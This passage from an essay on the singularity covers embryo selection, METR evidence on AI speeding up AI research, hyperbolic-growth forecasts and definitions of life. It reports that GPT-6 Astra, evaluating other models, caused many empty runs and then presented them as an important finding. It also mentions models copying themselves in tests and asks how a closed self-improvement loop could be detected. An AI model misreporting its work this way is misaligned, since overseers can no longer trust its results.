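| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | less than 65 |
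| Best of 10, for 10 generations | less than 130 |

The single-generation figures assume that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is then, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points. The best of a thousand is 3.24 standard deviations above it, so having a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. Repeating the selection over several generations works better, because each new couple combines variants that no single earlier couple had. These gains also shrink as the useful variants become common and the embryos differ less.

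A laboratory would see a spread of roughly 7.5 points if it knew the effect of every relevant variant. Present predictors capture far less, and the gain falls in proportion to their accuracy. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points with the predictors of the time. Companies have advertised larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering clients more than six points from ten embryos. Predictors become less accurate when they compare siblings, because part of their accuracy in the general population comes from family circumstances that siblings share. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos.

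The ten-generation figure also needs caution because IQ describes a person's position relative to other people, and no test can measure a score 130 points above the average. The estimate suggests that selection could eventually produce people well beyond the present human range, but we cannot infer from it what they would be able to do.

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make the breeding much faster. A laboratory would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos, without anyone being born in between. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs, though human cells have proved much harder to work with. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that a cycle might take six months or less. At six months each, ten cycles would take five years.

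These cycles resemble the six-month rounds in the first table, but the embryos do no research, so the scientists running the programme would be no more intelligent after the tenth cycle than before the first. The feedback loop is complete only when the selected children have grown up and started to improve the method themselves. If that happens at 25, a full round takes five years of breeding, nine months of pregnancy and 25 years of growing up, or almost 31 years. Even if the new adults then reduced the breeding time to zero, the next round would take nearly 26 years.

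People also become more capable without any change in their genes, by accumulating knowledge and dividing up work. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. This kind of improvement can happen faster than once per generation, since a scientist can use a better instrument on the day it arrives. But every new scientist still needs a long education, and machines can use the same books and instruments. Brain implants fall in between, because their software can improve quickly while new hardware requires surgery and trials. A working whole-brain emulation would be a program, so it could improve at a pace much closer to AI's.

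People born through embryo selection might not spend their lives improving it. If they wanted the fastest progress, they would probably work on AI, where a round of improvement takes months. Embryo selection would then have led to a runaway in machine intelligence, and both selection and AI could fairly be called its causes. This is unlikely unless AI stalls or governments hold it back for decades, because a child born at the end of 2026 won't turn 25 until 2051. AI might also improve genetic predictors and the handling of stem cells, which would speed up every stage of the biological route except childhood.

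### How fast the machine loop is turning

The best-known evidence on machines comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the *time horizon*. The researchers gave the same tasks to AI models and to people with relevant expertise, and timed the people. A model's time horizon is how long these people take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

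In March 2025, the leading models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested.

A constant doubling time is exponential growth, however, and a runaway requires the doublings to get shorter. They did for a while. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This small rise probably means little because the two updates use different tasks, but the figures don't show the doublings getting even shorter during 2026.

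Some of the earlier acceleration may also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A slightly better model could therefore jump from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. By METR's estimates, leading models moved through the easier two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and 2025, starting with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes.

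The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for several such uncertainties and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more trustworthy than the figure of 27 hours.

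Time horizons measure what models can do, and they would rise even if AI contributed nothing to its own development, as long as companies kept buying chips and hiring researchers. To find out whether AI is speeding up its own development, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

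This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does not yet give a value for r. If work that used to take six months now takes three, the next stretch might take a month and a half, which would be a runaway with an r of 0.5. It might equally take another three months, in which case AI would have sped up research once and r would be 1 from then on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, which came with Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because with them included the pace itself has risen.

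*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into three stages to see where it might weaken. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces a more capable AI. Computing power matters in the middle stage, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. If research effort grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 41%, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises it tenfold.

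Some economists had argued that a shortage of computing power would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules that out, but he still finds it plausible that the shortage will start to limit progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them without more chips. He concludes that the evidence makes a runaway more likely but that it "still could go either way". Without a runaway, he expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster, and he doubts that people could cope even with that.

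### Work that is hard to check

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. The rules determined who won each game. Some AI research is work of this kind, such as making a program run faster, but researchers also have to choose which questions to study and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

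Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI has accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's newer tests suggest the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models have improved on this task in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

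Epoch AI also tried to automate its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation and graded the results by the standard its employees must meet. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to choose between versions of itself.

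A pilot experiment from the previous round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows how such a fault could spoil a self-improvement loop. GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A company that redesigned its next AI because of that finding would be fixing a problem that did not exist. Hong and colleagues also had to drop one task from the test, making a basic chart, because an AI could already do it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

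OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own laboratory. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks without help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Because 46% is close to half, the research result implies a time horizon of a few hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate and calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times the one Google observes.

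These findings are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, a six-month round would still take 1.2 months, and at 95% it would take nine days. All of the remaining time would be spent on human work, so a true runaway could begin only when the research no longer depended on that work.

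Forecasters disagree about how soon that will be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. METR's assessment had surprised them by putting AI's contribution about five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher under human supervision by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it already has the equivalent of an intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt the earlier of these dates. Even if both dates are ten years too early, though, machines would get there before a child selected as an embryo today finished school.

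### What would show that the loop has closed

A speed-up measures how much AI helps people improve AI. In a closed loop, AI does all the research between one version and the next, including deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. The clearest test would be to give a model a fixed set of computers and no human help, and measure how long it took to produce a successor that was better by a set amount. The successor would then repeat the task on the same computers.

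The computers would have to stay the same, or new chips could account for the gains. The definition of "better" would have to include work like Epoch's, which no program can grade, or the models might improve only at passing tests. The test would also need several rounds. Rounds taking 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months would suggest an r of 0.8 and a runaway under way, while rounds taking 6, 3 and 3 months would suggest a single jump. METR's comparison at Anthropic measured something different, because people were still directing the research and the company's computing power was still growing.

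Companies are unlikely to run such a test just to settle the question, and many people would consider it reckless. Their choices might reveal the answer sooner. Lifland and colleagues define an AI researcher as superhuman, roughly, if a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A company that had reached this point could close the loop, but it would still have to show that r was below 1.

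Anthropic has set itself an earlier warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from other AI developers. Companies have the most reason to keep secret the measurements that would reveal a closed loop, so the public might learn of one only some time after it happened.

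## Whether the record of life points to a single date

Some writers see a research loop run entirely by machines as the latest stage of an acceleration in life and human history that began billions of years ago. They think this acceleration follows one curve, which reaches infinity in this century. A singularity would then be a feature of life as a whole, and AI would be the form it happened to take on Earth. Calculations from population figures and two lists of milestones have put the date of the singularity at 2027 or 2029.

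### Growth with an end date

For a population N, hyperbolic growth means that dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. To see why such growth has an end date, it is easiest to follow 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt. Putting in N²/C for dN/dt leaves −1/C, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line must reach zero on some date, t*. Before then, 1/N = (t* − t)/C, and turning both sides upside down gives

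N = C/(t* − t).

Each doubling takes half of the time that remains.

In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to N, so dN/dt = N/T and N = N₀e^(t/T). The quantity 1/N halves at equal intervals, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. A population that doubles every 50 years takes about 500 years to grow a thousandfold, and it remains finite at every later date. A hyperbolic population whose first doubling also takes 50 years grows a thousandfold in 99.9 years and becomes infinite at 100.

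One factor of N in the square is there because more people have more children. The other requires each person's contribution to growth to rise with population size. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) derives this from a feedback loop in which people do the research. Better technology lets the population grow faster, and a larger population improves technology faster.

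### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed the best-known formula of this kind in *Doomsday*. They began by observing that fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food. But people can talk and cooperate, so a larger human population might get better at overcoming natural hazards, as if it were a single player in a game against nature.

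To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly C/(t* − t), and the estimates typically differ from it by about 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. The choice of Friday the 13th was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Newsweek's Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

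At the start of 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | more than 8 |

The formula had a good record for a forecast of human affairs. For more than three decades, its population estimates were too low rather than too high. In 1987, the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date.

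But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and the formula required it to keep rising. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Pregnancy takes nine months, so no human population can double in six, and the formula had to fail before its date even if people had unlimited food and room.

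When the predicted day came, the population was a little over 8 billion, and many governments were worried about having too few births. By 2020 the formula's population figure was already more than three times too high, as the table shows, and that error refutes the fit. The passing of the date alone does not refute it, because the margin of error runs until 2032.

### What the 1960 authors expected

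Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. They thought this reduction would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned others' proposals for legislation and for heavy taxes on larger families.

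Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the formula with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a joke and partly as a warning that people should act before the planet's limits forced change on them. It is less clear whether he favoured compulsion. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found a letter in von Foerster's archive from a woman in Nova Scotia, who said that women would soon solve the population problem themselves if the law and their doctors let them choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

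She was largely right. The world's birth rate, as Shendruk notes, has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, the cut the three engineers had asked for. The decline came mostly from couples' own decisions, although some governments, above all China's, used compulsion. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is a fair criticism of the equation, in which growth per person can only rise, but it is less fair to the paper, which ends by discussing how to make families smaller.

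### One population curve or several

The fit looked like evidence that population growth had followed one law for two thousand years. The paper calculated that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence available to her. Using newer estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, Yakovenko finds several patterns instead of one. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with the population multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. It then gradually became faster than exponential. Around 1700 it suddenly accelerated again, and from then until 2000 it followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030.

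The curve that fits the data before 1700 also has a singularity, but in the year 3130. A forecaster using those data in 1700 would have predicted a date eleven centuries later than one using data from the next 300 years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, and a forecaster could not have predicted either from the earlier population figures.

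The 1960 formula also fails for the distant past. It gives a world population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out themselves and said that their assumption about communication would be meaningless that far back.

Since 2000, population growth has fallen below the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak half a century later, in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion. In both forecasts, the population levels off and then shrinks.

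### Milestones on the same curve

Writers have used lists of milestones to judge whether life as a whole has been accelerating, which human population cannot show. Kurzweil took one of his lists from the physicist Theodore Modis. Its 27 entries run from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to about 1995. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a list of 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

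The social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted both lists into rates by dividing 1 by the number of years between each milestone and the next. For example, Modis puts writing and the first large civilisations 4,907 years ago, and Greek democracy and the Buddha 2,437 years ago. The gap of 2,470 years gives a rate of about 0.0004 milestones a year.

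Kurzweil had called this acceleration exponential, but Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits it far better. For the Modis list, the rate is about 2.054/x, where x is the number of years left before 2029, with an R² of 0.9989 (an R² of 1 would mean that the formula accounts for all the variation). For Panov's list, the best formula is 1.886/x^1.01, where x is the number of years left before 2027, with an R² of 0.9991.

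At any point, the rate of milestones is high enough to fit about two into the time left before the date. Two billion years before the date, they came about once every billion years, and two thousand years before it, about once every thousand years. At the start of 2026, the Modis curve had three years left, so its rate was 2.054/3, or 0.68 milestones a year, which is about one every year and a half. Panov's curve had one year left, which gives a milestone about every six months. These milestones are supposed to be comparable to the invention of farming or the Industrial Revolution.

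Korotayev does not expect the milestones to arrive at anything like this rate. He reads the date as a turning point, after which change slows over the long term. His main reason is that world population followed a curve of the same form, with almost the same end date, and began to depart from it in the early 1970s. He thinks the pace of the milestones began to slow at about that time too.

He also suggests why population and milestones might go together. Alexey Fomin calculated that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, and that the gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. This is roughly what one would expect if more people make more inventions. But most of the curve covers the time before people existed, when the milestones were events like the first complex cells and the first mammals. A theory about inventors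 does not explain why those events fit the same curve.

In his 2020 version of the analysis, *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev still predicts a slowdown. In a 2025 article, however, he, Akaev and Ilyin give a probability close to one that human-level AI will arrive by 2027–2029 and begin an era of technological singularity. These views might be reconciled, for instance if AI arrived and the pace of milestones still fell afterwards. But if the same date can mark the start of either a slowdown or a runaway acceleration, the curve is little help in predicting what will happen next.

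### How the lists produce the curve

Korotayev had "serious doubts" when he first saw these lists, and he still has many complaints about their choice and dating of events. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov produced almost identical curves, though they worked independently and shared no sources.

The two lists also differ in many of the events they include. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and Korotayev himself calls the correlation between them "really weak". If both lists measured the same underlying process, we would expect them to share more events. They could still give the same curve if Modis and Panov spaced their events in the same way.

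Modis's milestones may well describe recent times in finer detail than the distant past. Each tenfold stretch of time from 100 years ago back to 10 billion contains between two and four of them. There are three between 100 and 1,000 years ago, for example, and three between 10 million and 100 million. This spacing is enough to produce a hyperbola. A historian who listed events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago would have gaps of 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the time since the event before it, so the rate of events is exactly 2/x, where x is the number of years since that event. This puts the singularity on the day the historian wrote the list, but the curve would show only that the historian had described recent times in finer detail.

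People may divide recent history into more milestones because recent events have left better records and their effects are more familiar. Modis puts the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main kinds of animal appeared, under a single date 430 million years ago, along with the first trees and the first reptiles, although these developments took place over more than 200 million years. Yet he lists the cars and radios of 1900 separately from the transistors and rockets of 1950. Someone looking back from a million years in the future might well treat everything from the steam engine to the internet as one event.

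A high R² does not rule this out. The rates in the Modis list span about eight powers of ten, and a large error looks small on logarithmic axes that long. The formula gives 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while Modis's dates give 1.65 million. This error of more than half a million years barely affects the fit.

The two quantities on the graph also depend on each other. The gap after a milestone cannot be longer than the milestone's age, because the next milestone has already happened. The limit is two million years for a two-million-year-old milestone and 200 years for a 200-year-old one. Only old milestones can therefore have very long gaps after them, whatever actually happened. Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis would typically give an R² well above 0.9.

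### How firmly the lists fix the date

Nearly all of the evidence for a smooth curve comes from the distant past, while its end date depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Moving that date by a century changes the time between the first stone tools and the singularity by less than 0.005%, which is far too little to affect the fit, but the same shift greatly affects how well the curve fits recent milestones.

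The date of 2029 is a compromise among values that are decades apart, as applying the 2.054 formula to single gaps in Modis's list shows. The gap that begins with the Renaissance implies a singularity in 2106. The next gap, the 125 years between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics, implies 2032. The 50-year gap after that implies 2003, and the last gap, of 45 years, implies 2042.

Panov's date depends just as heavily on his choice of final milestone. If the exponent is rounded to 1, the 41 years from the information revolution of 1950 to the end of the Communist bloc in 1991 give a date of almost exactly 2027. If he had instead chosen the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003, the same calculation would have given 2050. Panov's own method gave 2004, and an earlier attempt by Sergey Grinchenko, using his own list, gave 1981.

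Population figures don't require anyone to choose milestones, but plotting them on logarithmic axes also fixes the date poorly. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. All three fit decently, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko could choose between them only by using data from after 2000, when growth had already begun to depart from the curve.

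A better test is whether the formula predicts milestones that were not on the list. After the internet, dated to 1995, it puts the next ones at about 2012, 2020 and 2024. The breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 could count as the first two. But Modis wrote in a 2021 article that the previous twenty years had produced nothing comparable to the internet, DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy, although the trend that believers in the singularity rely on implied about five such milestones. The last few years of AI might change that verdict, but the formula cannot determine how an AI model compares with the discovery of DNA's structure, so someone would still have to judge that.

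### S-curves and growth modes

Modis also makes a more general objection to Kurzweil. He argues that growth in nature follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of one for growth without limit. The rate of logistic growth is dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/M), where N is the quantity that is growing, M is its ceiling and T sets the time scale. While N is small compared with M, the second bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of M, then slows towards zero. Modis thinks the growth of complexity reached this midpoint around 2000.

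This is a good warning against extending any steep curve, and the history of world population supports it. But it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. A forecaster who fitted one to the farming economy in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution, which began a new curve with a much higher limit. Korotayev and LePoire report in *The Singularity in Big History* that contributors to their book on the subject disagree about whether the long trend leads to a technological singularity, levels off in a logistic curve or forms no pattern at all.

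In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson fitted a series of exponential growth modes to estimates of total world production over two million years. Production doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. In this account, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then shifts fairly quickly to a new, much faster mode, but production never becomes infinite.

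The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a jump of similar size, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought such a mode might appear within a century, but he called the evidence weak, and it rests on only two earlier jumps. In his model, the doubling time of 6.3 years applies to industry once it dominates completely. The real world economy has been growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

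The data do not clearly favour Hanson's modes over a single hyperbola. Three exponentials, each much steeper than the last, look a lot like a hyperbola on logarithmic axes, and they have more adjustable constants. Estimates of production before about 1800 are mainly uncertain population figures multiplied by uncertain incomes, so they add little to the population figures alone. The sharp change that Yakovenko finds around 1700 counts in Hanson's favour, because a single curve should not have one. But population growth kept accelerating for more than two centuries afterwards, while an exponential mode would have had a constant growth rate.

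The accounts give different reasons to expect a singularity. If one law had driven all of history towards 2027, the singularity would be due then whatever people were working on. Hanson thinks a new growth mode needs a cause as specific as farming or factories, and he considers machine intelligence the most likely one.

Population figures suggest that for centuries, more people produced more inventions, which supported still more people. This loop weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to a faster-growing supply of inventors. Machines that could do research might restore the loop, since a company that earns more from its AI can buy more computers to run it on, and the acceleration could then resume without a rise in the birth rate. The timing would depend on how well those machines did research, which nobody can work out from the dates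 of past events in biology and human history.

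## What counts as life, and whether intelligence needs it

A list of milestones that runs from the first cells to the internet treats both as steps in one history. Someone could object that the internet doesn't belong there, because it is not alive and living things made it. AI, too, might be the next stage of life or only life's most impressive product. The answer depends on what counts as life, and researchers disagree about that. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) collected definitions from 68 experts and had three language models score how closely each pair of definitions agreed. The scores showed a continuous spread of opinion rather than distinct camps.

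### Five accounts of life

The best-known definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". NASA's *Life on Other Planets* presents it as a non-binding working definition that the agency does not use to design missions. An advisory panel wrote it around 1992, and one of its members, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, explained it term by term to Mullen (2013) in *Forming a Definition for Life*. "Chemical" excludes computer programs, which the panel discussed, but NASA did not expect to find computers on Mars. "Capable" applies to a whole population, because a single animal may be sterile or about to die. "Self-sustaining" means that the system contains all the information it needs to evolve, not that living things need no food. Chemists can make RNA evolve in a test tube by adding proteins that copy it, but Joyce does not count this as life, because those proteins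 evolved elsewhere and cannot evolve in the tube.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a different account of life in the early 1970s, which they called *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps making the parts that carry out those processes, along with a boundary that holds them together. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough to go on reacting. A car factory does not qualify because it makes cars, while its own machines come from other factories. Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of the definition because something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

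The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". Life replicates information about how to arrange atoms, so the atoms can be of any kind. Tegmark sorts living things by what they can redesign within a lifetime. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because their bodies and behaviour both come from evolution, and they can redesign neither. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn languages and trades but have little control over their bodies. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both its body and its behaviour.

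The chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed *assembly theory*, which gives each object an assembly index. This is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. Joining the eleven letters of ABRACADABRA one at a time takes ten steps, but building ABRA in three steps, adding C, A and D in three more, and then attaching a second ABRA takes only seven. A very complicated object might form once by chance, but thousands of identical ones imply that something has been selecting and repeating the steps. In 2021, Cronin's group reported that, among the samples it tested, molecules with an index above about 15 came only from living things or their products. Robert Hazen and colleagues have since calculated that some molecular ions in minerals could pass that threshold without life.

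The computational account goes back to von Neumann, who asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Agüera y Arcas describes von Neumann's answer in an interview, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025). The machine carries a tape of instructions. One part of it, A, builds whatever the tape describes, and another part, B, copies the tape. If the tape describes both A and B, the machine can build a complete copy of itself, including the tape. Using the tape both as instructions and as something to copy avoids an endless regress in which each description has to contain a full description of itself. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In cells, ribosomes act as A and the enzyme DNA polymerase acts as B.

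Agüera y Arcas builds on this to define life as a "self-modifying computational phase of matter". A phase is a way matter can be organised, like ice or steam. He thinks this one arises because things that copy themselves outlast things that do not. He overstates von Neumann's result when he says it proved that anything that replicates must be a computer. Von Neumann's design shows one way for a complex machine to reproduce and pass on changes. Simpler things can copy themselves directly, without interpreting a separate description.

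### Five test cases

Definitions of life usually fail because they include something that seems dead or exclude something that seems alive. Cleland and Chyba (2002) point out in *Defining ‘Life’* that a definition based on metabolism has trouble excluding fire, which takes in fuel and gives off waste. The table below applies the five accounts to two familiar puzzles from biology and three cases that matter for AI. In the table, a "self-copying agent" is an AI program that can copy its own files to another computer and run them there.

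| Case | NASA's definition | Autopoiesis | Tegmark | Assembly theory | Computational view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Only together with its host cell | No | Yes, inside a host | A sign of life | Yes, as part of a larger system |
| Mule | Not on its own | Yes | Not as a whole animal | A sign of life | Yes |
| Language model | No | No | Doubtful, since people copy it | A sign of life | Yes, as part of human technology |
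| Self-copying agent | No, since it is not chemical | No | Yes | A sign of life | Yes |
| Company | No | Disputed | Only if it founds others like itself | Unclear, since its parts are hard to count | Yes, as part of human society |

Assembly theory gives "a sign of life" because it detects what selection has produced, whether or not the object itself is alive. Both a smartphone and a mouse would qualify. Walker argues in *Life doesn't have to be biological* that it is a mistake to think of life mainly as biological organisms.

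Experts disagree even about how NASA's definition applies to the biological cases. Joyce says that a virus fails because it evolves only by using information in its host. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* suggests that the definition might include viruses and exclude mules. Mules, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, are healthy but almost always sterile. Joyce can reply that the system as a whole has to evolve, not each individual. Cleland and Chyba find this unsatisfying, because separating "life" from "living things" looks like a way to save the definition. *The essence of life* gives a better reason for the separation, which is that only a lineage can undergo Darwinian evolution and only an individual can sustain itself. On that view, NASA's definition combines two different properties, and a mule can sustain itself but cannot undergo Darwinian evolution.

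A language model keeps its complexity, but companies make the many copies of it. Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that two language models, given suitable software, had copied themselves in some of their tests. Joyce suggests asking where the information needed for evolution is, and for such a self-copying agent, most of it is still elsewhere. The agent carries its own files, but the knowledge of how to make its chips and keep the power on is in people and factories, so the agent is much like a virus with the computer industry as its host.

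Followers of Maturana and Varela disagree about whether companies are autopoietic, or self-producing. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that organisations are, because each decision in them leads to further decisions. Varela resisted extending the idea in this way. A cell physically makes its own molecules and membrane, but a company does not produce the people it hires.

### Whether AI would be a new stage of life

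Under NASA's definition, no program could be alive, however intelligent it became, so AI would remain a product of living things. A singularity in life would have to be a chemical event, such as the release of organisms with a new kind of genetic material, designed by AI, that went on to evolve without help. But Joyce also told Mullen that the panel cared about Darwinian evolution because it lets complex systems persist in a world that changes unpredictably. Nobody on the panel could think of another process that would do the same, and he said finding one would be "a huge breakthrough". An AI that redesigned itself as its circumstances changed might be using such a process. If so, it would be odd to exclude it from life just because it lacked natural selection.

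Autopoiesis, as a criterion for life, has little to do with intelligence. Today's AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. It would become part of a living system only if machines took over all that work, from mining ore to replacing worn-out chips. Even then, it would be debatable whether a worldwide industry had a boundary in the way a cell does. The singularity in life would occur when this industry could carry on without people. That could happen long after an intelligence explosion or before one, because the industry would not have to be more intelligent than the people who founded it.

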